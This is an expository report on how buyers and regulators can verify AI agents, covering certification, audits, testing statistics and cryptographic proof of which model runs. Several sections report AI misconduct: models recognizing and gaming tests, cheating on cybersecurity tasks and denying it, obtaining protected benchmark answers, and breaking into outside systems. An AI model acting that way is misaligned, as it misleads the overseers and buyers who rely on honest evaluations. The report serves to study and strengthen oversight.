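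Buyers may provide another check. KPMG says more than 250 security leaders from large companies belong to the consortium that helps shape the standard. These leaders have good reason to want a demanding standard, since their companies buy agents. But KPMG joined the consortium when it got its certificate, so at least one member has an interest in keeping the standard easy enough to pass.

### Whether certified agents fail less often

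The number of tests an agent took is weak evidence that AIUC-1 makes agents safer. Showing that would require comparing how often certified and uncertified agents fail in use, which neither Schellman's guide nor CFO Dive's report on KPMG does. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in the firm's American business, called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it gives no immunity from risk.

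Comparing serious incident rates between certified and uncertified agents reliably would be hard. Serious incidents are rare, so the study would need many agents. If 2% of uncertified agents had a serious incident each year and certification halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to find the incidents, and certified builders might keep better logs and so report more of them.

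Even a clear difference in failure rates between certified and uncertified agents might not be due to the certificate. Careful builders may be more likely to apply, so certified agents could fail less often even if certification changed nothing. The certificate would still help a retailer pick the safer agent, but it wouldn't justify requiring every builder to get certified. Alternatively, builders with something to hide might be the most eager to get certified, as some websites were with TRUSTe's privacy seal. AIUC's insurance claims could eventually provide useful evidence, particularly if AIUC published claims for each version of the standard.

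### The Delve allegations

In 2026, critics accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates, of giving customers nearly identical SOC 2 reports. Delve denied wrongdoing.

Similar wording in SOC 2 reports proves little on its own, because the reports contain a lot of standard language and young software companies often use the same cloud providers and policy templates. But the results of the auditor's tests should differ, because each company has its own employees, software changes and mistakes. If many unrelated companies had the same results, it would be hard to believe that anyone had done the tests.

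The case also shows a weakness that exists whether or not the allegations are true. A copied report can look convincing by itself, and the copying becomes noticeable only when many reports are compared. Buyers have little chance to do this because they normally see only one supplier's report, and the sellers who chose the auditor have little reason to. A body that collected every report could do it easily.

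One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose open-source software connects applications to many AI models. Attackers got malware into that software. Even a genuine SOC 2 report would not have ruled this out, so the attack does not show that a bad audit let the malware in.

A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company's safeguards exist and generally work, often by looking at a sample. Suppose a company made 1,000 software changes last year and the auditor picks 25 at random to see whether a second engineer reviewed them. If one change skipped review, the auditor has a 2.5% chance of picking it. An attack that happens after the audit period won't be in the sample. An attacker with stolen credentials may also be able to publish the company's software without going through its review process.

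Good controls make such an attack less likely, so an honest audit still has some value. But neither the malware nor a year without an attack could show whether LiteLLM's reports were true. AIUC-1 would have had a similar limit, because an agent can pass every test and install a compromised update a month later.

### Auditing the developer

If Alder and Birch run on the same developer's model, both depend on that developer's safeguards. An agent's certificate covers little of what happens inside the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that make the most capable models. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, and two work for AIUC, so they know the field well, but some could gain from more demand for audits.

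They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one system can miss risks elsewhere. The system that customers use may be well protected while an internal version has fewer safeguards and more powerful tools. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Safeguards on a public product also offer little protection if thieves can steal the underlying model and run it without them.

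They define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much an auditor can see and how little it has to take on trust. The costs are very rough estimates, and the last column gives the outlook when the paper appeared in January 2026:

| Level | Length | Main access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
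| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the system's inner workings, safety documents, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and buildings | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

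At level 1, the auditor mostly tests the system with questions and attacks, and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. This can reveal obvious dangers and failures of basic safeguards. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

At level 2, the auditor gathers most of the evidence directly. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff about how they really make decisions, and checks that the model it is auditing is the one customers get. This can catch sloppy work and selective reporting of good results, but not problems in parts of the company the auditor didn't sample.

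A level 3 auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them, and can detect most concealment. Level 4 is meant to work even against a company determined to cheat, and would be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The dates for both levels depend on large investments in the necessary tools beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

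The break-ins of 2026 suggest how much the audit level matters. They happened during internal tests, so a level 1 auditor testing the released product would have had no reason to examine those tests. A level 2 auditor might have noticed the break-ins if its sample had included the tests. A level 3 auditor would have had the authority and time to examine the test machines, but would still have needed to think of checking them.

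### When findings should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model, relaxes a filter or gives the system a new tool. They propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

An auditor might report that Alder resisted a set of attacks while running a named model version, with a $200 refund limit and no access to payment details. Raising the limit to $2,000 would invalidate the finding about refunds but might not affect a finding about customers' addresses. A certificate with only an expiry date doesn't show which findings still hold after a change. It would remain valid for months after a risky change, and it would lapse on schedule even if nothing had changed.

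Some findings also need rechecking more often than others. A company's safety culture changes slowly, so an auditor can examine it in depth from time to time. A new release or a serious accident should trigger a review, and software can continuously monitor changes in how a model responds.

A developer that needed a new full level 1 audit for each of six releases a year would pay an estimated $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Conditional findings would reduce this cost, because the auditor would repeat only the work that a change affected. But somebody has to notice the change, and a seller who benefits from an old finding has a reason not to mention it. Automatic checks like those Chauvin and colleagues used on model providers could help, although they would not reveal that a builder had raised its refund limit.

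### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for the most advanced models:

- Controls to monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and to keep it from hacking into systems.
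- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The fourth layer addresses a real problem: an internal team may find a danger and still lose the argument with managers who want to keep going. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the internal team also reports to independent directors, others with power over the company will hear its warning.

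The third layer is vaguer. Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm for three weeks of testing through the public product, and the other might open its records for a year. The criticism is sound, though Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

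The accord also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". For now, a company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation, so the agreement to accept outside audits itself depends on reputation, which the audits are supposed to supplement.

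### Plans for independent assessment

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, would require audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Every six months, each developer would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

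The auditor would get access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to report any limits the developer placed on its work. If it learned that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Center. This requirement resembles the automatic expiry that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it depends on the auditor's judgment. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

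The draft is much less useful to a retailer choosing a returns agent. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not cover leaked addresses, wrongly refused refunds or most agent builders. It would also exempt audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the retailer couldn't get them from the government. Developers would have to publish some information about their risk assessments, including how far they used third parties.

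The draft would protect auditors from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophic risk materialized in a model they had audited. The exception is deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection is understandable, since few firms would accept a modest fee for work that could expose them to a billion-dollar claim. But it also removes one reason for auditors to be strict. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower protection that depends on auditors following good practice and leaves victims someone to hold liable.

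Britain has concentrated on increasing the supply of auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, growing about 30% a year, if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. Independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market, so much of this activity was not independent checking.

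A shortage of auditors makes it harder to replace a bad one, so a larger supply would help. But the forecast covers only how much assurance will be sold, not how accurate it will be. If sellers choose their auditors, more competition could also lead more firms to offer lenient audits.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An AI developer could likewise pass every required audit while the retailer's customers suffered from failures that no auditor had to look for.

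### Who chooses, pays and checks

These schemes differ in how much control they leave to the company under examination:

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The seller | The seller | The accounting profession, under AICPA rules |
| ISO 42001 | The seller | The seller | Accreditation bodies |
| AIUC-1 | The seller, from firms AIUC accredits | The seller | AIUC |
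| Assurance level 3 | Not settled, but with rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | Someone other than the developer | An oversight body that sees the full report |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| House draft | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Level 3 comes closest to the reforms that worked in Gujarat, but it doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American board that oversees public company auditors. Such a body could compare reports from many clients and spot any that are suspiciously similar.

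Among the current proposals, the House draft has the strongest checks on auditors. The Center could order a further audit to reproduce an earlier auditor's findings, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. It could also revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But developers would still choose among the licensed firms, so a firm known for being strict could lose business. Since the Center would already have a list of qualified auditors, Congress could remove this problem by having the Center assign them at random and pay them from a common fund.

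## How much safety a test record can show

Even a strict, honest auditor can report only what its tests show. If Alder handles several hundred hostile messages without a serious failure, the retailer still has to decide what to expect from the next 10,000 returns.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of failing seriously on every task, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is

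(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as too high to be plausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest plausible failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean tasks, the agent could still fail on about 1% of tasks. To show that it fails no more than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million clean ones.

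A good agent can easily fall short of such a standard. Alder badly mishandles one case in 10,000. Proving that its failure rate is no higher than that would take 30,000 cases without a failure, and an agent with exactly that rate has only a 5% chance of handling them all without one. To have an even chance, it would have to fail less than once in 43,000 cases. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

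The cost of testing depends on the target. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes an evaluation that ran agents on more than 21,000 tasks for about $40,000, or just under $2 a task. At that price, 30,000 tasks would cost about $57,000 and three million nearly $6 million. A large developer could afford either, but a small one could probably afford only the first.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

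Engineers faced this limit long before AI agents existed. In the early 1990s, the best-known target for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators didn't apply that target to software faults, because no available method could show that software met it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if software has run for some time without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the observer should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would therefore need to have seen it do so for a billion hours already, which is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system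 with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't remove the problem, because the faults that show up most often get fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that became less than four times as reliable when its testers increased the total testing time twelvefold.

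The returns agent is easier to test than a flight computer because it handles separate requests, and a tester can run them faster than customers send them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million years. They called such figures optimistic, partly because somebody also has to check whether each answer was correct. For an agent, checking the answers may take more work than any other part of testing.

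Another option is to design the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time never allowed a claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also had separate safety mechanisms. The retailer can similarly use a simple program outside the agent to block every refund above $200. The retailer then doesn't need three million tests to rule out a mistaken $5,000 refund.

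### Reputation as a starting belief

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that an agent is safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before anyone tested it. A firm's reputation can supply this starting belief, which statisticians call a prior.

Suppose the retailer knows that an agent is either careful or careless, and that careless agents fail ten times as often. It gives an unknown builder an even chance of having made a careful one, and a respected builder a 90% chance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the agent is careful after a clean test:

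| | Before testing | After 500 clean tasks | After 5,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if careful, 1 in 1,000 if careless* | | | |
| Unknown builder | 50% | 61% | 99% |
| Respected builder | 90% | 93% | 99.9% |
| *Failure rate of 1 in a million if careful, 1 in 100,000 if careless* | | | |
| Unknown builder | 50% | 50.1% | 51% |
| Respected builder | 90% | 90.0% | 90.4% |

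For the more common failures, 5,000 clean tasks nearly erase the difference between the two builders, but for the rarer ones they barely change what the retailer believes. The unknown builder would need about 2,400 clean tasks to match the respected builder's untested agent on the more common failures, and about 244,000 to match it on the rarer ones.

A failure is much more informative. If the respected builder's agent failed once in 500 tasks, the retailer's confidence in the first case would drop from 90% to about 59%.

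Reputation and testing are therefore partly complements. Tests can replace a builder's reputation as grounds for trust where failures are common enough to show up in them, and reputation matters most where failures are too rare to test for. A builder with more to lose also has more reason to report its test results honestly.

But the starting belief needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. That person must have thought the chance was nearly even before the test began.

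They also worked out how much a developer's past products can contribute. If an observer starts with no view of how often the developer succeeds, and its last *n* products were all safe, the chance that the next one is safe is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

It would take eight safe models in a row to justify the 90% in the table, and 98 to justify 99%. Even these figures assume that the next model is as likely to be safe as the earlier ones were. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was probably optimistic, because nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

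### Where the arithmetic fails for agents

The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Suppose a tester writes 30 hostile messages, each in ten wordings. A model that resists one wording will often resist the other nine, so the retailer may have closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The highest plausible failure rate is then nearer 10% than 1%.

Copies of a model share its weaknesses too, so adding a second agent to check the first may help less than expected. If each misses one problem in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But if the second agent misses a tenth of the problems the first misses, both will miss one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently,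 partly because inputs that were hard for one version were hard for the others.

The assumption that every task carries the same risk fails when someone attacks the agent. If one message in a million would make the agent reveal an address, ordinary customers will almost never send it, but a thief who finds that message can send it every day. To judge the risk from attackers, the retailer needs to know how long skilled people tried to break the agent and what tools they used, rather than how many ordinary tasks it completed.

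The count of clean cases starts over each time the model is updated. A retailer with 1,000 returns a day needs a month to collect 30,000 clean cases, so if the model changes every month, the retailer will never have enough for the current version. Results from earlier versions are still useful as a starting belief, but even a repair can introduce a new fault. A more capable model is also not necessarily more dependable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* cites research finding that recent gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

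Finally, test tasks differ from real ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, running each model eight times per task. The models could usually try out their work on sample cases, but the researchers graded it on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the work scored 18 points lower (out of 100) on the hidden cases than on the sample ones. The models overestimated their hidden scores by an average of 21 points. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero.

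The average gap falls to 12 points without two tasks whose sample data deliberately came from a different setting. Cole and colleagues also selected tasks that leading models found hard, so the gap could be smaller on routine work. But the gap varied enough between models to mislead a buyer. Gemini 4 Argon ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the visible ones.

People can also apply standards that an automatic test leaves out. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that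 passed the automatic test. Some rejections were for poor style rather than broken code, and the models had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be different today.

### Models that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about where a transcript came from, and its answers were combined into a score for how much the transcript looked like a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the models scored the test higher between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the company's newest model in the study did better than its other models.

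Asking models directly whether they are being tested probably makes them look more perceptive than they are when nobody asks, and public transcripts may not resemble a developer's real traffic. Still, the ability to recognize tests seems to be spreading. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

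A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a buyer only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioral audits and found that the awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

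A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when told that a task measures its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behavior. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

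Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The sentence in peralice's experiment hinted at the purpose, so the two findings may be compatible. Because the error can go either way, the retailer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

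Some models also cheat to get a better score. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Answers to public tests also leak onto the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the protected answers. Good test design helps a great deal. Cole and colleagues kept their grading system separate from the agents' workspace and found attempts to cheat in only 1.3% of 2,912 runs, and no agent raised its score by tampering with the grader.

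### What to look for in a test report

Suppose Alder's builder shows the retailer a report that Alder was tested on 500 hostile messages and had no failures. The retailer should first ask whether the builder had seen the messages beforehand. If so, the builder could have adjusted Alder until it passed, and the result would be weak evidence of how Alder would handle other messages. An outside tester can keep the messages hidden and replace them once they become known.

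The retailer should also ask how many times the builder ran the test. An agent like Birch gets through 500 tasks without a serious failure 61% of the time, but if its builder runs three such batches and publishes only the best, the chance that the published batch shows no serious failure rises to 94%. Choosing the best of eight attempts at each task would have raised the scores of the seven strongest models in *OWE-Bench* by 14 to 18 points. An independent tester with no stake in the result has less reason to publish only the best runs, particularly if it has promised in advance to publish every run.

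Published failures are useful even when the score is good, because the retailer can see whether the failed tasks resemble its own work. They can also show that a score is too low. As *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out, a capable agent may fail because the test lacked a tool it needed or the grader was too rigid.

The report should name the model version, the tools and the settings, since small differences can matter. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design the aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14 points, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four. The report should also have an expiry date, and lapse sooner if the version, tools or settings change. AIUC-1's quarterly tests at least limit how old a result can get. A test can't confirm that the retailer is getting the version named in the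 report, so the retailer still needs another way to check.

The most relevant trial uses the retailer's own work. The retailer could run the agent on 6,000 past returns with payments switched off, and have staff compare its decisions with the ones they made at the time. If they found no serious failures, the rule of three would put the rate of such failures below one in 2,000 for similar returns, counting only failures the staff could recognize. Past returns probably include few attacks, so the retailer would also need to test the agent against attacks.

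OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method for chatbots. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional tests. OpenAI's forecasts of how often models would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

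In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replays with tests built from difficult prompts. In 13 cases where a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the tests 7 times. But replays badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would pass off a calculation as a web search, suggesting 1.7 times per 100,000 replies when the later rate was 35.

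Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. They were more accurate for most of the behaviors that changed substantially. The previous model's record was therefore a decent guide to behaviors that had changed little, so testing was most useful for the others.

Developers keep their customers' conversations private, so outside testers may have to use public ones. When OpenAI used public conversations instead of recent private ones, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI says accuracy fell most for technical tasks and agents, so an independent test of an agent may be less realistic unless the deployer or the developer shares its data.

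### Learning from near misses

Serious failures are too rare to be a useful way to compare most agents, but near misses, in which an agent tries something dangerous and a safeguard stops it, are more common. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every serious failure. Alder would then have a near miss in one case out of 100, and Birch in one out of ten. In a trial of 500 cases, the retailer could expect about five near misses from Alder and 50 from Birch.

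The ratio will vary between agents and between dangers. Blocked attempts to issue large refunds may reveal little about the risk of leaking addresses, and a log won't include dangers nobody thought to watch for. Even so, minor incidents can justify revising an estimate of the risk of major ones. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests, though none of those incidents was a catastrophe.

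As with disclosed incidents, a low count of near misses may only mean that a builder reports little. Suppose Alder has 20 near misses in a month and its builder detects and reports 90% of them, while Birch has 100 and its builder reports 10%. The retailer sees 18 reports about Alder and 10 about Birch. If it rewards the lower number, it picks the more dangerous agent and gives Alder's builder a reason to stop looking for near misses.

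The retailer can estimate how many problems each builder misses by planting harmless ones, such as fake customers who ask for somebody else's address. If Alder's builder reports 45 out of 50 and Birch's reports five, the retailer can scale up the monthly counts to about 20 and 100. This works only if the builders can't tell which problems are fake and detect real ones about as often as planted ones. The retailer could also promise not to hold a near miss against a builder that reports it promptly, and treat any it discovers itself as a reason to leave.

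## Proving which model and which rules are running

Even if Alder's test report lists the agent's model version, instructions and $200 refund limit, the retailer can't tell whether the agent answering its customers today is the one that was tested. It can ask the builder, but a builder that had secretly switched to a cheaper model would give the same answer as one that hadn't. Better evidence can come from the computer that runs the agent, from a mathematical proof attached to each answer, or from comparing the answers with those of a known copy of the model.

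### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed report from secure hardware that identifies the software running on it by its hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The hardware also encrypts the memory that the software uses, so even the company operating the server can't read or change what is inside.

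If Alder ran on the kind of system that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Attestable Audits*, the retailer's check would go roughly like this:

1. A tester examines a version of Alder and publishes the fingerprints of its software and its model.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes the fingerprint of the software it loads. That software then computes the fingerprint of the model.
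3. The chip signs both fingerprints with a secret key that nobody can extract from it. The signed report also contains a random number that the retailer has just sent, so the builder can't reuse an old report, and an encryption key that the server has just created.
4. The retailer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.
5. If everything matches, the retailer uses the server's new key to encrypt its customers' messages. Only that server can read them, so the builder can't get a report from one machine and send the work to another.

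The report covers only what the hardware and software measured. Raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 changes the fingerprint if the limit is part of the measured software, but not if the software looks it up in a database. If Alder sends each message to a model on the developer's servers, the retailer needs a second report from those servers.

Even a harmless bug fix changes the fingerprint, so someone has to examine the new version or decide that it doesn't need examining. This extra work is a nuisance, but the changed fingerprint is useful when audit findings are supposed to lapse after a product change, because the next check will detect the mismatch.

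The protection slows models only slightly when engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, and 3% slower on eight. Standard software lost 30% to 40% of its speed in some set-ups, largely because it sent the GPU many small commands and each one had to be encrypted. Bundling the commands removed most of the loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the hardware was secure. They also didn't time the attestation, but *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds on a machine with an earlier Nvidia chip.

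### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

With a cryptographic proof, the retailer doesn't have to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the model's weights (its parameters). With each answer, the provider includes a proof that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about them.

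The method turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations that all hold only if every step was right. In a simplified version, let *e₁*, *e₂* and so on be the errors in the equations, which are all zero in an honest calculation. The checker picks a random number *r* and tests whether

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … = 0

If any error isn't zero, a list of *n* equations can pass the check for at most *n* − 1 values of *r*. With a trillion equations and about 2 × 10³⁷ possible values, a false calculation has less than one chance in 10²⁵ of passing. Further steps let the checker run this check without seeing the equations.

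Three such systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic staff built with academic and industry researchers. Solberg (2026) describes a rival system in *Sable*, and Song (2026), an independent researcher, describes another in *FlashProve-Next*. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Tokens are the words and word fragments that models process.

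| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | One answer in about 570 seconds |
| Computing cost compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times | About 103 times |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
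| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Part of the answer checked | One token by default | Every token | A random sample of the work |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The overhead multiples have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they do show rapid progress. The only earlier proof of the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve averages about nine seconds.

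All three systems have limits that matter to a buyer. FlashProve works on at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and the retailer's returns policy alone might be longer. Solberg adds that FlashProve's default proof covers only the one token after that text, and that a stricter setting checks a whole answer, but by a looser standard. Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees, but doesn't promise that the running code matches the verified version.

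FlashProve and Sable also don't prove the model that most customers use. They prove a whole-number version, because exact proofs need whole numbers and models normally calculate with decimals that different chips may round differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard set of texts. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored less than two points below the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version, and the tester would have to test it. Sable also doesn't hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal those of a closed model.

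Song keeps the original arithmetic and checks random pieces of it, allowing for rounding. If a fraction *f* of the work is wrong and the proof checks *k* pieces, it misses the problem with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

When half the work is wrong, checking 20 randomly chosen pieces misses the errors about once in a million times. But a dishonest provider could repeat the random draw in private until it missed them, so the strictest setting checks 105 pieces in each of three groups. Even then, a provider can get just under half the work wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 691 pieces per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving.

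*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that avoids most of this computation. An older system takes 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama-2-7B. The new method records the whole calculation in a commitment within 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along a path through the model. Its proof is larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and checking a single path could miss a fault elsewhere in the model.

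The provider doesn't need to prove every answer. Song suggests that it commit to all of them and then prove a random 1%, which would roughly double its computing costs. If it had used the wrong model for 500 answers, the chance that none of them came up would be

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A builder that expects this has a more than 99% chance of being caught if it swaps models, far higher than if customers could only watch for bad answers.

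### Comparing answers with a known copy

Statistical checks, like those researchers ran on hosting companies and resellers, are much cheaper. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model while the provider's randomness is switched off, and tests this method on companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Song reports that the method separates a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. The test in *API-TAIL* stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 honest endpoints. Each audit cost cents in provider fees and took a few minutes of GPU time.

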